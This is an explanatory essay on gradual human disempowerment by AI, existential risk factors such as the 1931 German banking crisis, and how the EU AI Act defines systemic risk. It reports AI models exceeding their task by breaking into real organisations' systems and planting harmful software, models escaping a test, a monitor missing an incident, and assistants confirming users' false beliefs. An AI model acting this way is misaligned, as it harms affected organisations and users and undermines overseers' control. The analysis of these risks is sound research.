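None of the six claims depends on an AI system disobeying anyone. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, argued that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly as it was told. Each company or ministry could get what it asked for, and the combined result could still be a world that hardly anyone wanted. The argument differs from the accumulative hypothesis, in which AI harms end in a collapse, because institutions may become more efficient as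 people lose control of them.

### How people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People can buy coffee because others grow, ship and brew it, and can pay for it mostly because they have jobs themselves. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other work. If AI can do nearly all mental work, workers may have nothing comparable to move on to.

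Companies would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power and run it all night, and minimum wage laws don't apply to it. A company that had a person check every decision would lose business to one that didn't. The shift could also begin before AI was able to do the work. Young people may not spend years training for a job they expect AI to take, and as skilled workers become scarcer, employers have more reason to automate. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

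Culture can be seen as a competition between ideas, habits and beliefs, which until now could spread only through people. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI removes that limit if it can write, pass on and select ideas by itself. A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of the text that companies use to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. Sydney did little harm, but it seems to have spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

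Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. A state that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed willing soldiers had a reason to extend political rights. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies, and used AI for its police, army and courts, would have less reason to do either. It might also be able to predict and prevent protests.

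Rentier states, which live mainly off oil or similar income, are the nearest thing to a test of this question. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue that governments should tax AI soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of the oil money on public jobs and services while allowing citizens little political power. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it stayed democratic. The comparison therefore supports the advice to act early better than it supports a prediction of poverty.

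### Why the systems might not correct each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread through the connections between companies, governments and the public. Governments might be expected to restrain companies, and public opinion to restrain governments, but for decades the tobacco industry used its money to sway both lawmakers and the public.

Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. If the government also policed AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they believed. Giving voters more direct control would limit that power but also leave the government more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

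This feedback could level off. If losing 10 units of economic influence cost people 5 units of political influence, and that loss cost them another 2.5 units of economic influence, and so on, the total loss would approach 20 units. As in a chain of failures, the total keeps growing without limit only if each loss causes another at least as large. Kulveit and colleagues show that the feedback could exist but do not estimate its strength, and they list measuring it as a task for future research.

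### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a milder and a more severe outcome for each system.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People grow richer, but their share of wealth and decisions shrinks | AI outbids people for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities |
| **Culture** | Human art and traditions flourish at the margins | People cannot understand the main culture, or it manipulates them |
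| **State** | People still vote, but AI largely writes, interprets and carries out the law | The state treats people as a nuisance or a threat |

Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity under relative cultural disempowerment to Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. The researchers compare humanity under absolute economic disempowerment to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

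The milder outcome could turn into the more severe one. Suppose people owned 1% of a vast economy and lived very comfortably on it. Their comfort could depend on nobody else wanting what they had. If AI-run companies later wanted the land that grew people's food, they might have no way to refuse.

### What a study of AI conversations found

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) was the first large study of disempowerment in real conversations with an AI assistant. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

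The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They could seldom confirm any of this from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used one AI model to filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another to rate the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe.

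| What the study measured | Example | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | A user hands Claude decisions in many parts of life | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
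| Signs that beliefs had become distorted | A user ends a relationship because of a false belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that actions had become distorted | A user sends a message Claude wrote, then regrets it | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether it rose because of a change in Claude, in its users or in the kind of user who leaves ratings.

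Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, except when they had already acted on Claude's words and regretted it. People may therefore like a misleading assistant until they discover the result, and a company that trained its models on such ratings could make the problem worse.

The rates are rough. The AI rater came within one step of human raters more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose test on a four-point scale. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see what a user did next unless the user mentioned it later in the same conversation. They believe they missed many cases of real harm as a result. They also studied only one company's assistant, and the rates in the table come from a single week.

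The study measures individual conversations, not society as a whole. Under its definition, a prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her own values is empowered, so an entire population could score perfectly and still have no influence over its government or economy. Conversely, voters with many false beliefs can still vote a government out. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, one link between the two levels: before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, even though their work reflects their members' values less well, important work could drift away from what people care about.

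### Would people keep their capital?

The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts that people may stop earning wages but questions whether they would become economically powerless. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn wages, their pay may stay close to the cost of running them, because anyone can make more copies. If they earn more than that, governments can tax them. On this view, the main danger is that a few people end up with nearly everything.

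Beren Millidge disagrees. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares humanity to Europe's landed aristocrats at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within a century or two they had become a minor force. Millidge gives five reasons why owners lose control when an economy changes quickly:

- New kinds of capital appear, as factories did, and old capital loses importance.
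- Investors can't buy a share of everything, because much of the growth comes from new firms that they can't easily invest in.
- They also can't tell in advance what a new venture will be worth, so they can't claim all of its profits, and some of the gains go to others.
- Small losses of this kind compound, until the original owners hold only a small share.
- Managers know far more about a business than its shareholders do, so they often control it in practice.

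A simple calculation illustrates the fourth reason. Suppose people begin with all the world's wealth, and each year 1% of what they hold passes to AI systems that keep it. People's share falls to half after 69 years and to a tenth after about 230. If total wealth grows by 10% a year, people will be about 360 times richer in year 69 than at the start, so they may not feel that they have lost anything. Millidge also expects people to live much better during this period, which might last many decades or even centuries.

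A tax could stop the decline in people's share of wealth. If governments took 1% of AI-held wealth each year and gave it to people, people's share would settle at 50%. With a 4% tax, it would settle at 80%. Whether people keep their wealth would then depend less on how quickly it passes to AIs than on whether they still control the government that collects the tax.

Readers of the essay's LessWrong version questioned the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this describes only the families who kept their titles, not the many who lost everything. Both can be right, and the first outcome, in which heirs stay rich, is roughly what relative disempowerment would look like.

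A third reader raised a more serious objection, that industrialists got rich for themselves, whereas a well-aligned AI would work for its owner. Aristocrats would hardly have lost out if a large share of the industrialists and workers had worked to enrich them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likewise argues that competition doesn't require AI systems to own property, since a person can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. Millidge himself sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AI agents, and expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or slowly growing autonomy.

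This objection is strong against Millidge's third and fourth reasons, which require AI systems to keep what they gain, but weaker against the fifth. Shareholders who don't understand a company can lose control of it while still owning every share, unless they can trust the AI that runs it to tell them what they would want to know.

Even if people as a group keep their capital, most individuals may not have much. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that rich people's capital tends to grow faster, because they save more of their income and can hire better money managers. Someone without capital who could no longer earn a wage would gain little from all the owners being human.

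### Would votes and honest AI advisers be enough?

People might also keep their votes, but the power of a vote depends partly on what citizens can do if a government ignores the result. They can strike, protest or refuse to pay taxes, and officials and soldiers can refuse to help. A government that didn't need any of them could hold elections and largely ignore the results. Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't regard continued elections as evidence that people are still in charge.

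*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that somebody would still be in charge. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most important governments. If researchers have worked out how to make AI do what its users intend, those leaders can have truthful AI advisers far more intelligent than themselves. The advisers would warn them well before they lost power, and the leaders would have good reason to listen. They would also deal repeatedly with the same few rivals, which makes agreements easier to keep, and AI could help them negotiate. The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

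If so, the most plausible forms of gradual disempowerment either leave a small elite in control or depend on misaligned AI. Control by an elite would still be bad for nearly everyone else. A citizen with no money and no effective vote may not care much whether a billionaire or a machine makes the final decisions. But an elite could later choose to share its power, which would be impossible if humans had none left.

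The same essay also tries to make the best case for the opposite view. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers in several rival blocs. Their AI flatters users and plays down long-term risks, which helps it sell, but it is not trying to seize power. People come to believe whatever justifies their use of it, for example that AI has a right to pursue its own projects, however pointless. Some people buy honest AI instead, but they build fewer companies and fall behind, and everyone else dismisses their warnings as an insult.

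The thumbs-up ratings in the study of Claude conversations slightly support this story, because they suggest people sometimes prefer an assistant that tells them what they want to hear. But a thumbs-up records only what a user liked at the time. Heads of government and company directors who stood to lose their own power would have much more reason to want an assistant that tells them the truth.

AI could also represent ordinary citizens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that looks after their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their proposals. A delegate could read a 2,000-page bill and tell its user which clauses would hurt her. That would help her understand complex legislation, but it would not restore her ability to make the government listen.

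### Would the loss be permanent?

Slow change gives people time to react. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a sudden AI takeover or coup leaves no chance to respond once the danger is obvious, whereas societies could watch gradual disempowerment develop, understand it better and use AI to help correct it. Jedlička's point that people tend to resist technologies that threaten them also applies here.

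The essay adds that AI may not be able to remain slightly misaligned for long. If AI is nearly aligned, people can set millions of copies to work on aligning it fully. If it is so badly misaligned that it sabotages this work, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. Gradual disempowerment in its purest form requires AI that stays slightly misaligned for decades, although it could also arise if people knew how to make AI truthful and chose not to.

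But the early stages might be pleasant. If crime falls, incomes rise and public services improve, voters have little reason to demand change. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that keep turning to visible emergencies while people slowly lose influence. By the time the loss hurts, people may have fewer ways to respond. A country that took work back from AI might also fall behind its rivals, as Christiano expected.

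Sienicki and Sienicki separate two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence, and they must have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Evidence that people have lost influence is not evidence that they can't regain it. For example, women had almost no formal political power in most countries in 1850, but they later gained it.

People would lose their influence permanently only if something kept making it harder to regain. If they had a constant 1% chance of regaining it each year, the chance that they were still powerless after 500 years would be less than 1%. But if the yearly chance started at 1% and halved every 20 years, the chance that they never regained it would be about 75%.

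Some possible causes would keep people from regaining control only for a while. Lost skills make recovery harder, but people can relearn them, especially with AI teachers. Competition between countries could fade if they reached an agreement or if one of them won. Automated police that prevented every protest would be a more durable obstacle, but someone would have to direct them. AI systems that acted to keep their influence and could outthink anyone who tried to remove them would also be more durable, but they are the misaligned AI of the usual takeover scenarios. Gradual disempowerment therefore looks most likely to become permanent if it ends with an entrenched elite or with AI that resists correction. Without either, it is hard to see what would make it last for thousands of years.

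### Would it be an existential catastrophe?

Even people who agreed that the loss was permanent could disagree about how bad it was.

| | People could regain influence | People could never regain influence |
|---|---|---|
| **People live well** | Not existential | Disputed |
| **People can't meet basic needs** | Possibly a global catastrophe, but not existential | Existential |

Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as existential even if living standards never fall. Most economic activity might go into calculations that no person understood or had any use for. People would no longer be able to direct the world's resources towards their own ends, and would have lost most of the futures they might have chosen. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that living standards would hold, because people need a lot of land and energy, and powerless people could not defend their claim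 to either. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post on their paper, goes further and says humans would be unlikely to survive for long. Millidge is less sure, and thinks survival would depend on how fiercely AI systems competed and whether they sought the same resources as people.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that shared their aims could pursue those aims better than they can. Similarly, a patient gives up control to a surgeon for an hour to get what she wants. On this view, humanity's potential would be safe, and refusing to hand over control might be the worse mistake.

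The comparison with a surgeon works only if the AI's goals match people's and continue to match them. A patient can also change surgeons, whereas humanity could not replace the AI after giving up control permanently. People would have to be right about the AI on the first attempt, and right about their own values too, since later generations could not revise those values. This is a strong argument for delegating in ways that people can reverse, but it doesn't show that a permanent handover that went well would be a catastrophe.

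A more radical objection is that humans have no special claim to the future. One reader of Millidge's essay argued that a peaceful loss of human power need not be bad if one thinks of advanced AI systems as people, who deserve to inherit the world just as human children do. Another replied that this amounts to surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and that one could make any outcome look good by deciding to value it. That reply overlooks that people can have reasons to care about their successors other than the fact that those successors won. But the objection depends on what the successors are like. Nick Bostrom has imagined a technologically brilliant civilisation in which nobody is conscious, a "Disneyland with no children", and few people who would welcome AI as humanity's heirs would welcome that.

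Sienicki and Sienicki observe that the answer also depends on which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count, and more evidence about AI could not settle those questions.

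## Do systemic failures make other existential catastrophes more likely?

A systemic failure that civilisation survives could still leave people less able to deal with something worse, such as an engineered pandemic or a reckless AI race. Toby Ord calls this an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe even if it isn't one itself.

### How Ord measures a risk factor

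Researchers usually divide existential risk by cause, such as asteroids or pandemics. Ord describes a different method in the 2020 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He takes the total existential risk over the next century, imagines pressing a button that removes one problem, and asks how far the total would fall. Health researchers can assess smoking in a similar way, since it kills through several diseases.

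His main example is war between great powers. He put the total existential risk at about one in six and guessed that ruling out such a war would remove a tenth of it, or about 1.7 percentage points. He thought the risk from asteroids was far below 1%, so easing tension between China and the United States might do more for humanity's survival than tracking asteroids.

The contributions of different factors to existential risk can't simply be added together, because the factors overlap. Suppose total existential risk is 10%, and that it would be 8% without great-power war and 9% without financial crises. Without either, it might be 7.5%, a drop of 2.5 points rather than 3, because financial crises do some of their damage by helping to start wars.

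If a problem has probability *f* of happening, and other existential risk is *r*<sub>1</sub> when it happens and *r*<sub>0</sub> when it doesn't, its contribution is

*f* × (*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub>).

The problem itself has to cause the difference between *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>0</sub>. A badly governed country may have more blackouts and more laboratory accidents, but preventing the blackouts wouldn't make its laboratories safer.

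Ord is sceptical of stories in which two unlikely disasters have to coincide. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying a very small risk also adds little. Ord put the chance that a natural pandemic causes extinction at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If extreme climate change had a 1 in 20 chance of happening and made that risk ten times larger, it would add only about 1 in 22,000.

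A risk factor matters most when it is fairly likely and affects one of the largest risks. Major systemic failures are common enough to count as fairly likely, but it is much harder to show that they affect one of the largest risks.

### War between great powers

*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (Clare, 2022) describes three ways conflict between great powers could lead to an existential catastrophe. Tension can prevent countries from cooperating against other dangers, a war can cause the catastrophe directly, or a war can combine with another risk. In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, Clare guesses that war has a 0.05% to 2% chance of directly causing such a catastrophe over the next hundred years, a 40-fold range that suggests how little anyone knows about this risk.

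A systemic failure could make war more likely within hours if a government mistook an accident for an attack. If a faulty AI update blacked out several countries during a military stand-off, their leaders might have to decide whether a rival was responsible before engineers had found the cause. In the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, which left little time for suspicions to grow. A failure inside a complicated AI system could take much longer to explain.

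Over several years, hardship could also bring more aggressive governments to power. Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview that mass unemployment caused by AI could be a risk factor for this reason. Governments might not know how to support citizens who no longer earned wages, and opportunistic politicians might demand radical policies. He pointed to the communist and totalitarian experiments of the twentieth century.

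### The German banking crisis of 1931

In July 1931 Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, collapsed. It had lent the equivalent of 80% of its capital to a textile company that went bankrupt. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, another large bank failed, and banks across the country closed for three weeks. Germany's central bank was short of reserves, and disputes with France over war reparations and a proposed customs union had ended any hope of foreign help. International tension thus made the financial failure worse before the failure affected German politics.

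Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, asked whether the Nazi party gained more votes in places that had relied on Danatbank. They collected data on 209 German cities and counted a city as exposed if the bank had a branch there or if the bank's business clients owned an above-average share of local companies' assets. About 46% of the cities were exposed.

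They then compared the election of September 1930, the last before the crisis, with that of July 1932, the first after it. The Nazi vote share rose by 17.2 percentage points in the average city. It rose by 2.9 points more in exposed cities than in others, after adjusting for population, religion, the share of manual workers and the province. Incomes also fell by about 8 points more in cities where Danatbank had been present.

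Lost income doesn't explain much of the political effect. Dresdner Bank failed in the same crisis and did about as much damage to local incomes, but the Nazi vote did not rise any faster in the cities where it operated. Doerr and colleagues think the difference lay in whom people blamed. Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi newspapers blamed him for the crisis. Exposure to Danatbank added 6 points to the Nazi gain in cities where anti-Semitic parties had won votes before the First World War, and 1.9 points elsewhere.

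Danatbank did not choose its locations at random, so something else about those cities might explain their extra Nazi votes. But before the crisis, support for the party had not been growing faster in exposed cities than in others, and Danatbank's clients were no deeper in debt than those of the other big banks. These checks are fairly convincing evidence that the bank's failure caused the extra votes.

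It is much less clear how much the crisis helped Hitler into power. If the Nazis gained an extra 2.9 points in 46% of cities, local exposure accounts for only about 1.3 points of their 17.2-point average rise. The crisis may also have won them votes across the whole country, as writers for their own newspapers believed, but the study compares cities with each other, so it can't measure an effect that was the same everywhere. Votes also weren't the only cause, since President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor soon after the party lost ground in the election of November 1932.

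The world recovered from the Second World War, so the war was not an existential catastrophe. But it produced the atomic bomb, which Ord regards as the first technology to make humanity a greater danger to itself than nature is. A banking failure therefore contributed, through a long chain of events, to the conditions in which people built the bomb.

The German case is good evidence that a financial failure can contribute to a political catastrophe, but it is a single, very unusual case, so we can't infer from it how often this happens. None of the 151 systemic banking crises between 1970 and 2017 led to a world war.

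### Pandemics and hasty use of AI

Effective Thesis' *Preventing Great Power Conflict* says that a major war could leave people more vulnerable to a pandemic, and that even tension short of war makes it harder for countries to respond to one together. A systemic failure could have similar effects, because laboratories, hospitals and vaccine factories all need electricity, supplies and a way to pay for them. If a dangerous virus began to spread during a long blackout, doctors might notice it late and manufacturers might be unable to make a vaccine.

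Since Ord's estimate of the existential risk from natural pandemics is so low, this route matters mainly for engineered ones. A failure that grounded aircraft and closed ports would also reduce the risk in one way, by slowing the spread of the virus.

The same page from Effective Thesis warns that rival countries might race to build more powerful AI and pay less attention to safety. In a 2018 talk, Brian Tse argued that war makes governments more willing to take risks to develop a technology first. He cited India's nuclear weapons programme, which followed its 1962 war with China. India did not test a nuclear device until 1974, so the example is better evidence that war motivates countries to develop weapons than that it makes them careless.

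A systemic failure could create similar pressure to act quickly, even without a foreign rival. If a country's power grid failed, its government might let an AI system direct the repairs before anyone had tested it properly, because people would die with each day of delay. Officials might then find it hard to take the work back. A financial crisis, on the other hand, could slow AI development. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, safety researchers might have more time to prepare for the next generation of models, unless companies laid them off to save money.

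### Dependence and leverage

Dependence on AI can raise other risks even before anything fails. If most of a country's hospitals and banks rely on one model, someone who can shut it down can make demands of the government, just as someone who can shut down a company's payments can demand a ransom from that company.

A misbehaving AI could have a similar advantage without making any threats. If it ran the power grid, people might leave it on for too long because switching it off might cause a blackout.

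Catastrophic attacks have been rare, but Ord observes that this may be partly because few people have ever had the means to carry one out. If a hundred times as many people gained the means, the historical record would be a poor guide to what they would do.

An AI system can also break into weakly protected systems without a hostile person or plan behind it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them online. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

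The infrastructure was weak too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In one incident, a model put harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside computers ran it. One belonged to a security company that the model had not set out to attack. This was a very small case of common exposure, since the computers had nothing in common except the library.

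These incidents were not a systemic failure. The company had switched off its usual safeguards for the tests, and each incident involved a single copy of a model working on the task it had been given. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, and it found no other incidents as serious in a much wider search of its records. The incidents therefore do little to suggest that AI systems will use society's dependence to seize power, but they are good evidence that an AI can do harm without wanting power and that the organisations it harms may not notice.

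When Anthropic tested new monitoring programs on the records, one type missed the most serious incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Other safeguards would have caught the incident, but in a widespread emergency the people responsible for those safeguards might be busy elsewhere.

### Disasters as warnings

A limited disaster can also make a later catastrophe less likely. Ord told Fitch that people learn a lot by trial and error, partly because a visible failure gives them the will to change things. Smaller disasters may be people's only direct experience of what could cause an existential one.

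The 2026 intrusions served as a warning even between competitors. In July, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a test and entered another company's systems. Anthropic searched its own records in response. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began and had found three incidents by the next day. It later tightened its monitoring and set stricter conditions for outside partners. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company also opened its internal systems to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI. In its September assessment, Anthropic cited the difficulty of testing models reliably as one reason to support slower frontier AI development.

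These were quick responses to mistakes that did limited damage, and most of them dealt with the kind of failure that had just occurred. People can also draw a terrible lesson from a disaster, as in the German crisis, when many voters turned to a party that blamed Jews for the collapse of a bank.

A disaster can make the world safer only if people identify its cause correctly and still have institutions that can act on what they learn. A larger disaster gives people a stronger motive to change but may leave them less able to do so, so the most useful warnings are probably events that frighten people without doing much damage. However, people who come through several near misses may decide that the danger was exaggerated.

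### How large could the indirect effect be?

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a major systemic failure this century. Suppose also that the risk of all other existential catastrophes, such as an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic, is 5% without the failure and 8% with it. The failure's indirect contribution is then

0.20 × (0.08 − 0.05) = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points.

The direct route, in which the failure itself causes an unrecoverable collapse, came to 0.1 points in the earlier calculation, which used the same 20%. The indirect effect is six times as large on these figures, but all the inputs are invented, and changing them would change the result a great deal.

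| Other existential risk without the failure | Other existential risk after the failure | Indirect contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | +0.6 points |
| 5% | 5.5% | +0.1 points |
| 0.5% | 0.8% | +0.06 points |
| 5% | 4% | −0.2 points |

The second row shows the break-even point. With a 20% chance of failure, the indirect effect exceeds the direct one if the failure adds more than half a percentage point to all other existential risks combined. That is a fairly small increase for anyone who thinks those risks are already several per cent.

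In the third row, the failure multiplies other risks by 1.6, as in the first, but those risks start ten times smaller, so the indirect effect is smaller than the direct one. People who worry most about AI takeover or engineered pandemics therefore have the most reason to worry that a systemic failure would increase those risks.

The last row describes a failure that serves as a warning and leads to reform. Nobody knows in advance which kind of failure will occur. If half of systemic failures raised other risks to 8% and half lowered them to 4%, the average contribution would be 0.2 percentage points, still twice the direct figure.

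This kind of reasoning is easy to misuse. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord said that almost anything good for society, such as better education, might reduce existential risk a little, and he worried that people could use this to justify work they already wanted to do. They might then neglect narrower work that would achieve more. Making blackouts rarer is worthwhile for many reasons, but giving rival governments a reliable way to tell each other that a blackout was an accident might do more to prevent a war.

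## How do laws and regulators treat the two kinds of risk?

Most AI laws regulate individual models and the companies that build them. Financial regulators have spent years preparing for many firms to fail at once, and have begun to extend that work to AI. European law uses "systemic risk" for some dangers that researchers usually discuss as existential, so the legal terms don't match this division between AI law and financial regulation.

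### What the EU means by systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. Capabilities are high-impact if they at least match those of the most advanced models. The full definition, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, also requires the risk to affect the EU market significantly, either because the models reach so many users or because they could foreseeably harm people's health, safety, security or rights, or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through companies that build products on the model to their customers.

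Article 51 determines which models the rules cover. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can consider how many people use the model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to do that many.

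The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51* keeps the same threshold. The threshold is beginning to look dated because it is a fixed number, while the definition of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models, which keep improving. A new model can therefore cross the threshold without being anywhere near the most advanced. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission gave higher priority in an internal note to reviewing the threshold than to the criteria for systemic risk.

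On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August, its AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

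### The four risks in the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names four systemic risks that developers who sign it must always assess:

- **Weapons:** a model makes it easier to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causes an accident with such materials.
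- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model distorts what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

Developers must look for other systemic risks too. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to economic security and the concentration of power. For each risk they find, they commit to testing the model, deciding whether the danger is acceptable and adding safeguards if it isn't. They also commit to using these results to decide whether to go on developing or selling the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

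The Code separates the essential characteristics of a systemic risk from contributing ones. The three essential ones come from the Act: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale along the value chain. The ability to set off chain reactions and being difficult or impossible to reverse are only contributing characteristics. A risk can therefore be systemic in EU law without the cascade that is central to systemic risk in finance, and without the permanence that makes a catastrophe existential.

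Loss of control easily fits the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, because it could arise from the capabilities of one advanced model, but failures involving many ordinary systems fit badly. Suppose 50 companies sell small AI programs to hospitals, and trained them all on the same mislabelled medical data. The programs could make the same dangerous mistake across a continent, but this would not count as a systemic risk under the Act because none of them has high-impact capabilities.

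An outage of a very popular advanced model is harder to classify. It would be serious because so many people use the model, but an outage of a less capable model with as many users would be just as serious, so the risk is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities.

The Code does cover some interactions between AI systems, listing collusion, failed coordination and conflict as possible sources of risk. But each developer assesses its own model, and can't know how thousands of agents built by its competitors will behave. The European Commission describes its thinking on how to regulate AI agents as preliminary.

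The deadlines for reporting incidents show a similar gap. Developers must report within two days if their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal, where engineers restored power within a day, might not count as irreversible. It could still count as a serious incident if it caused deaths (a ten-day deadline) or serious property damage (fifteen days).

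### Is the EU using the wrong word?

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues reviewed academic work on large-scale AI risks for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). They selected 86 of 1,781 documents and sorted the risks they found into 13 categories, including loss of control, economic disruption, discrimination, environmental damage, warfare and irreversible social change. They used the EU's definition of systemic risk, but noted that it differs from the term's usual meaning in finance.

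Uuk and colleagues found that these risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time. That fits poorly with a law that has each developer look for the risks of its own model. However, the review can't show that its 13 categories of risk belong together. The researchers searched for "existential risk", "extinction risk" and "societal harm" as well as "systemic risk", so they were bound to find a wide variety of dangers. They also set out to describe other academics' work, without judging whether the risks were plausible.

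In *Does the focus on the existential risks of AI detract from attention*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Association for the Study of Science and Technology, Orwat, Staab and Gazos argue that the AI Act attributes risks to individual providers or users, and so misses harm that arises when many of them interact. Their examples include feedback that amplifies damage, dependence on dominant companies and failures that cascade along value chains. They add that people often discuss several of the Act's systemic risks, such as loss of control, as existential.

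Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, raised a practical version of this worry in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft of the Code. It warned that work on the draft's main categories could leave too few resources for systemic risks supported by better evidence. It also objected to handling such risks entirely at the level of the model, without considering where people use it.

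There is still a good case for the legal usage, because a law has to give duties to somebody who can carry them out. A model's developer can test it, protect it from theft and delay its release, but nobody can test the combined behaviour of 10,000 firms. The definition also lets regulators act on loss of control without first deciding whether it would be existential. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code turns the Act's general requirements into concrete standards that will probably make the leading companies safer.

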